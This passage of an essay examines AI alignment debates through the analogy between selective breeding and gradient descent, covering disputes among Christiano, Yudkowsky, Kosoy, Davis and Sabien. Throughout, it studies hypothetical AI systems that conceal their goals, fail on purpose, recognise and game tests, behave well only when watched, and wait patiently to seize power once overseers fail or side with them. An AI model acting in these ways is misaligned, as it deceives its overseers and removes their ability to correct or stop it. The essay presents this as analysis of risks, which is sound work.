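Another of Christiano's arguments is less helpful here. Yudkowsky often imagines AI systems that hide their abilities while they wait for an opportunity. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so gradient descent selects against any system that holds back. Kosoy answers that an AI trained where data is plentiful could still fail on purpose in a field where data is scarce. Even if Christiano is right about hidden abilities, training does not select against hidden motives in the same way. An AI can be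 as impressive as its developers like while concealing what it wants, and if they reward it for seeming friendly, training favors the concealment.

### Starting without a friendly superhuman

Kosoy's other objection is that friendly humans already exist, while friendly superhuman AI does not. Someone breeding humans for friendliness would only have to make an existing trait more common. Nearly everything that makes a person capable of kindness would already be in the population, and the breeder would not need to understand it.

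The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* concedes that selective breeding works only with traits the wild animals already have, because it is too slow to build new ones from scratch. But she thinks the comparison favours AI, because training starts from a blank network and still produces fluent English, which nobody could get by breeding dogs. On this view, developers don't need a friendly ancestor. However, because training can build almost anything from scratch, developers can be less sure of what it has built.

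Before developers start shaping their character, large language models have already learned from human writing, which contains plenty of kindness. Zack M. Davis, who wrote the dialogue, considers this an advantage because developers can train a network on examples of what people value without first defining it. He expects the advantage to shrink as more of AI's ability comes from reinforcement learning and less from human text. Human writing also contains no examples of how a friendly superhuman behaves.

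Selection can take a population well beyond where it started, as it did with the Illinois maize and the tame foxes. Breeders can also improve two traits together even when the genetic correlation between them is moderately unfavourable, as they did with milk yield and fertility. A programme to breed friendly and intelligent humans could therefore make progress on both traits even if selecting for one tended to reduce the other somewhat.

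But geneticists estimate these correlations in existing animals, and prolonged selection can change them. No breeder selecting for friendliness has also raised an animal's intelligence by anything close to the gap between a dog and a person, so nobody knows whether the friendliness would last.

The optimist in the dialogue expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay roughly loyal and friendly as they began to surpass humans, though she would rather not put them in charge of the world. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* questions this, suggesting that superintelligent dogs might create ideal owners who would love them and play with them more than any human could. These dogs would still feel affection for owners, but they might ignore the original humans, alter them by force or even kill them while building a paradise for dogs.

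This is a reason to prefer Christiano's 2018 target, docility, since a docile dog would let people stop it. Whether corrigibility is the simpler target is disputed. Yudkowsky's institute tried and failed to find a coherent formula for it, which he takes as a sign that the idea may be unworkable. Christiano calls the failure weak evidence, because society has put very little effort into the problem and the institute would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

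### Traits that nobody checks

In 2025 Davis complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had devoted a whole chapter to natural selection without answering the comparison with breeding, and asked for their response. Duncan Sabien, who works at their institute but not as a technical researcher, replied on his own behalf.

Sabien's main example is the tiger. Tigers hunt animals that have trouble telling orange from green, so selection favoured coats that hid tigers from their prey but did not prevent a colour that people find glaring. Sabien argues that training similarly shapes an AI only in the ways developers know to check, and that a trait they overlook could take almost any form. Such a trait might not matter for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. Sabien also mentions pugs and bulldogs, which developed breathing problems even though breeders had a clear target and knew the animal well.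 Sabien expects AI to be worse, because dog breeders start with an animal whose basic nature is fixed and can change it only within limits.

Sabien illustrates the problem with a drawing in which a few lines stand for the tests. Developers hope to grow a particular simple shape that fits between the lines, but many other shapes would fit just as well.

Davis replied that this picture is misleading because training is not equally likely to produce every shape. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally correspond to far more settings than complicated ones. In a network with 40 weights, each either on or off, a simple rule that depends on 10 of them leaves the other 30 free, so about a billion settings produce it. A complicated rule that depends on 30 leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 settings produce it. Even if a thousand complicated rules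 passed the same tests, a random search of the settings would find the simple rule about a thousand times as often as all of them together.

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* accepts that a simple solution can keep working beyond the cases it was selected on. For example, the shortest program that correctly does a certain kind of arithmetic on every number up to a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) would probably be right about larger numbers too. This is so even though a vast number of possible programs are right up to a googol and wrong afterwards. The pessimist denies only that the same will hold for an AI's goals.

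Davis also replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which gives them much tighter control than a dog breeder has. In his view, the danger is that they will choose the wrong examples. He therefore thinks Sabien's side must address whether the simplest behaviour that fits the training data is harmful, which can't be settled by counting the other behaviours that would also fit.

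Sabien accepted that networks favour simple behaviour but did not think the tendency was strong enough to solve the problem. He wanted developers to show that they can choose the right data before anyone assumes that they can. A colleague of Sabien's added that the simplest behaviour might still look bizarre to people, because the data can contain regularities that nobody has noticed. Davis agreed that this happens, citing a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which showed that image-recognition systems often rely on patterns that help to identify an object but mean nothing to a human. But he considered this a more manageable problem than the one in Sabien's drawing, because researchers can study regular behaviour in advance.

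By the end, their disagreement was fairly narrow. Davis also thinks superintelligence is terrifying, and said he would be even more worried if someone showed that the simplest behaviours networks learn are far from human values.

Tigers and pugs also illustrate different problems. A tiger with a duller coat could presumably have hunted just as well, so a preference for simplicity, or one more test, might have dealt with the colour. A pug's narrow airway comes with its flat face, and more precision would not completely separate the two. Emergent misalignment fits both Davis's view and Sabien's. Training on insecure code shifted a model's other behaviour recognisably towards that of a villain, as Davis would expect if training is regular. But nobody had asked for this change, and the researchers discovered it only by checking behaviour unrelated to code.

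### From few options to great power

A commenter on Gillen's reply to MacAskill argued that the comparison with breeding leaves out the most important part of the contraception story, the enormous range of new options that technology gave people. An AI's options would grow in a similar way if it went from answering questions as an assistant to being able to take over and run its own technology. It would then almost certainly find better ways to get what it wanted without people supervising it.

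According to the commenter, nobody can test for this in advance. Developers could give the AI power a little at a time, but if it were disloyal, each step would give it more real power to use against them. They could also try to trick it into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but it wouldn't believe them, just as a man wouldn't believe researchers who told him he was emperor of the galaxy. A comment on *Broadening the training set for alignment* raises the same problem with any test that is very unlike a model's training, because such tests look fake. Current models already recognise many tests that are much less extreme.

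In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano rejects the idea that training must carry over from low to high intelligence in a single drastic change, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. Pope (2023) supports this view in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that humans gained their powers abruptly for reasons specific to evolution, in which each generation's learning mostly died with it. If he is right, human history gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

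Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, according to a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People can learn from failures only up to a certain point, after which a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. However smoothly AI crosses that point, its good behaviour has to carry over. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thinks earlier experiments and failures can teach them how.

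The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of change. Training in small steps keeps each new AI close in intelligence to the last, but the AIs' opportunities could still change suddenly. An AI only slightly more capable than its predecessor might be the first that could win a conflict with people.

If Christiano's overseers work, many trustworthy systems of nearly the same ability would be watching the new one, and a slight advantage would not let it take over. It could take over only if the overseers failed together or sided with it. How suddenly an AI's options expand therefore depends on whether the earlier steps succeeded, and the objection is strongest if they didn't.

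Some participants in the debate also expect plenty of warning before an AI could take over the world. They argue that an AI with bad tendencies could do many less extreme kinds of harm, and that people would see some of these first as companies released more capable systems. This seems likely for an AI that is impulsive or careless. But a patient one, like the general waiting for enough battalions, would have a reason to cause no trouble until it could win.

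A more modest plan would require people to take less on trust. They might need an AI only for research projects of about a year, similar to projects it has already completed well, and could then use its help to make the next system safe. They could do this without knowing how the AI would behave with absolute power, but they would still have to know that it wouldn't start behaving differently once it believed nobody was checking closely, which raises Kosoy's worry about gaming again.

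### An animal that understood the programme

The history of breeding is most useful for judging Sabien's objection. Broilers and Holsteins support the warning that unchecked traits can get worse, and Holsteins also show that breeders can reverse the damage once they measure it.

The nearest precedent for gaming is Ofria's digital organisms, which passed his test without understanding anything. They show that selection alone can produce a population that behaves well only when tested, but not how much worse the problem becomes when the organisms being selected know what the tester wants. No breeder has had to consider that possibility. If a fox at Novosibirsk had understood that wagging its tail would decide whether it had pups, the staff could not have taken its wagging at face value.

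No breeder has produced an animal that could take control from people. Several of the tame foxes escaped and came back, which is weak but encouraging evidence that they were attached to people, but the farm was also where they got their food. Dogs live peacefully with owners who control the doors and decide whether a dog that bites will live. Nobody has seen how dogs would behave if they had that power over their owners.

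Christiano's imaginary breeding programme is the only one discussed here whose subjects would understand what was happening to them and might one day outwit their breeders. Nobody has run it, so his estimate of how long the subjects' friendliness would last is an educated guess about human nature.
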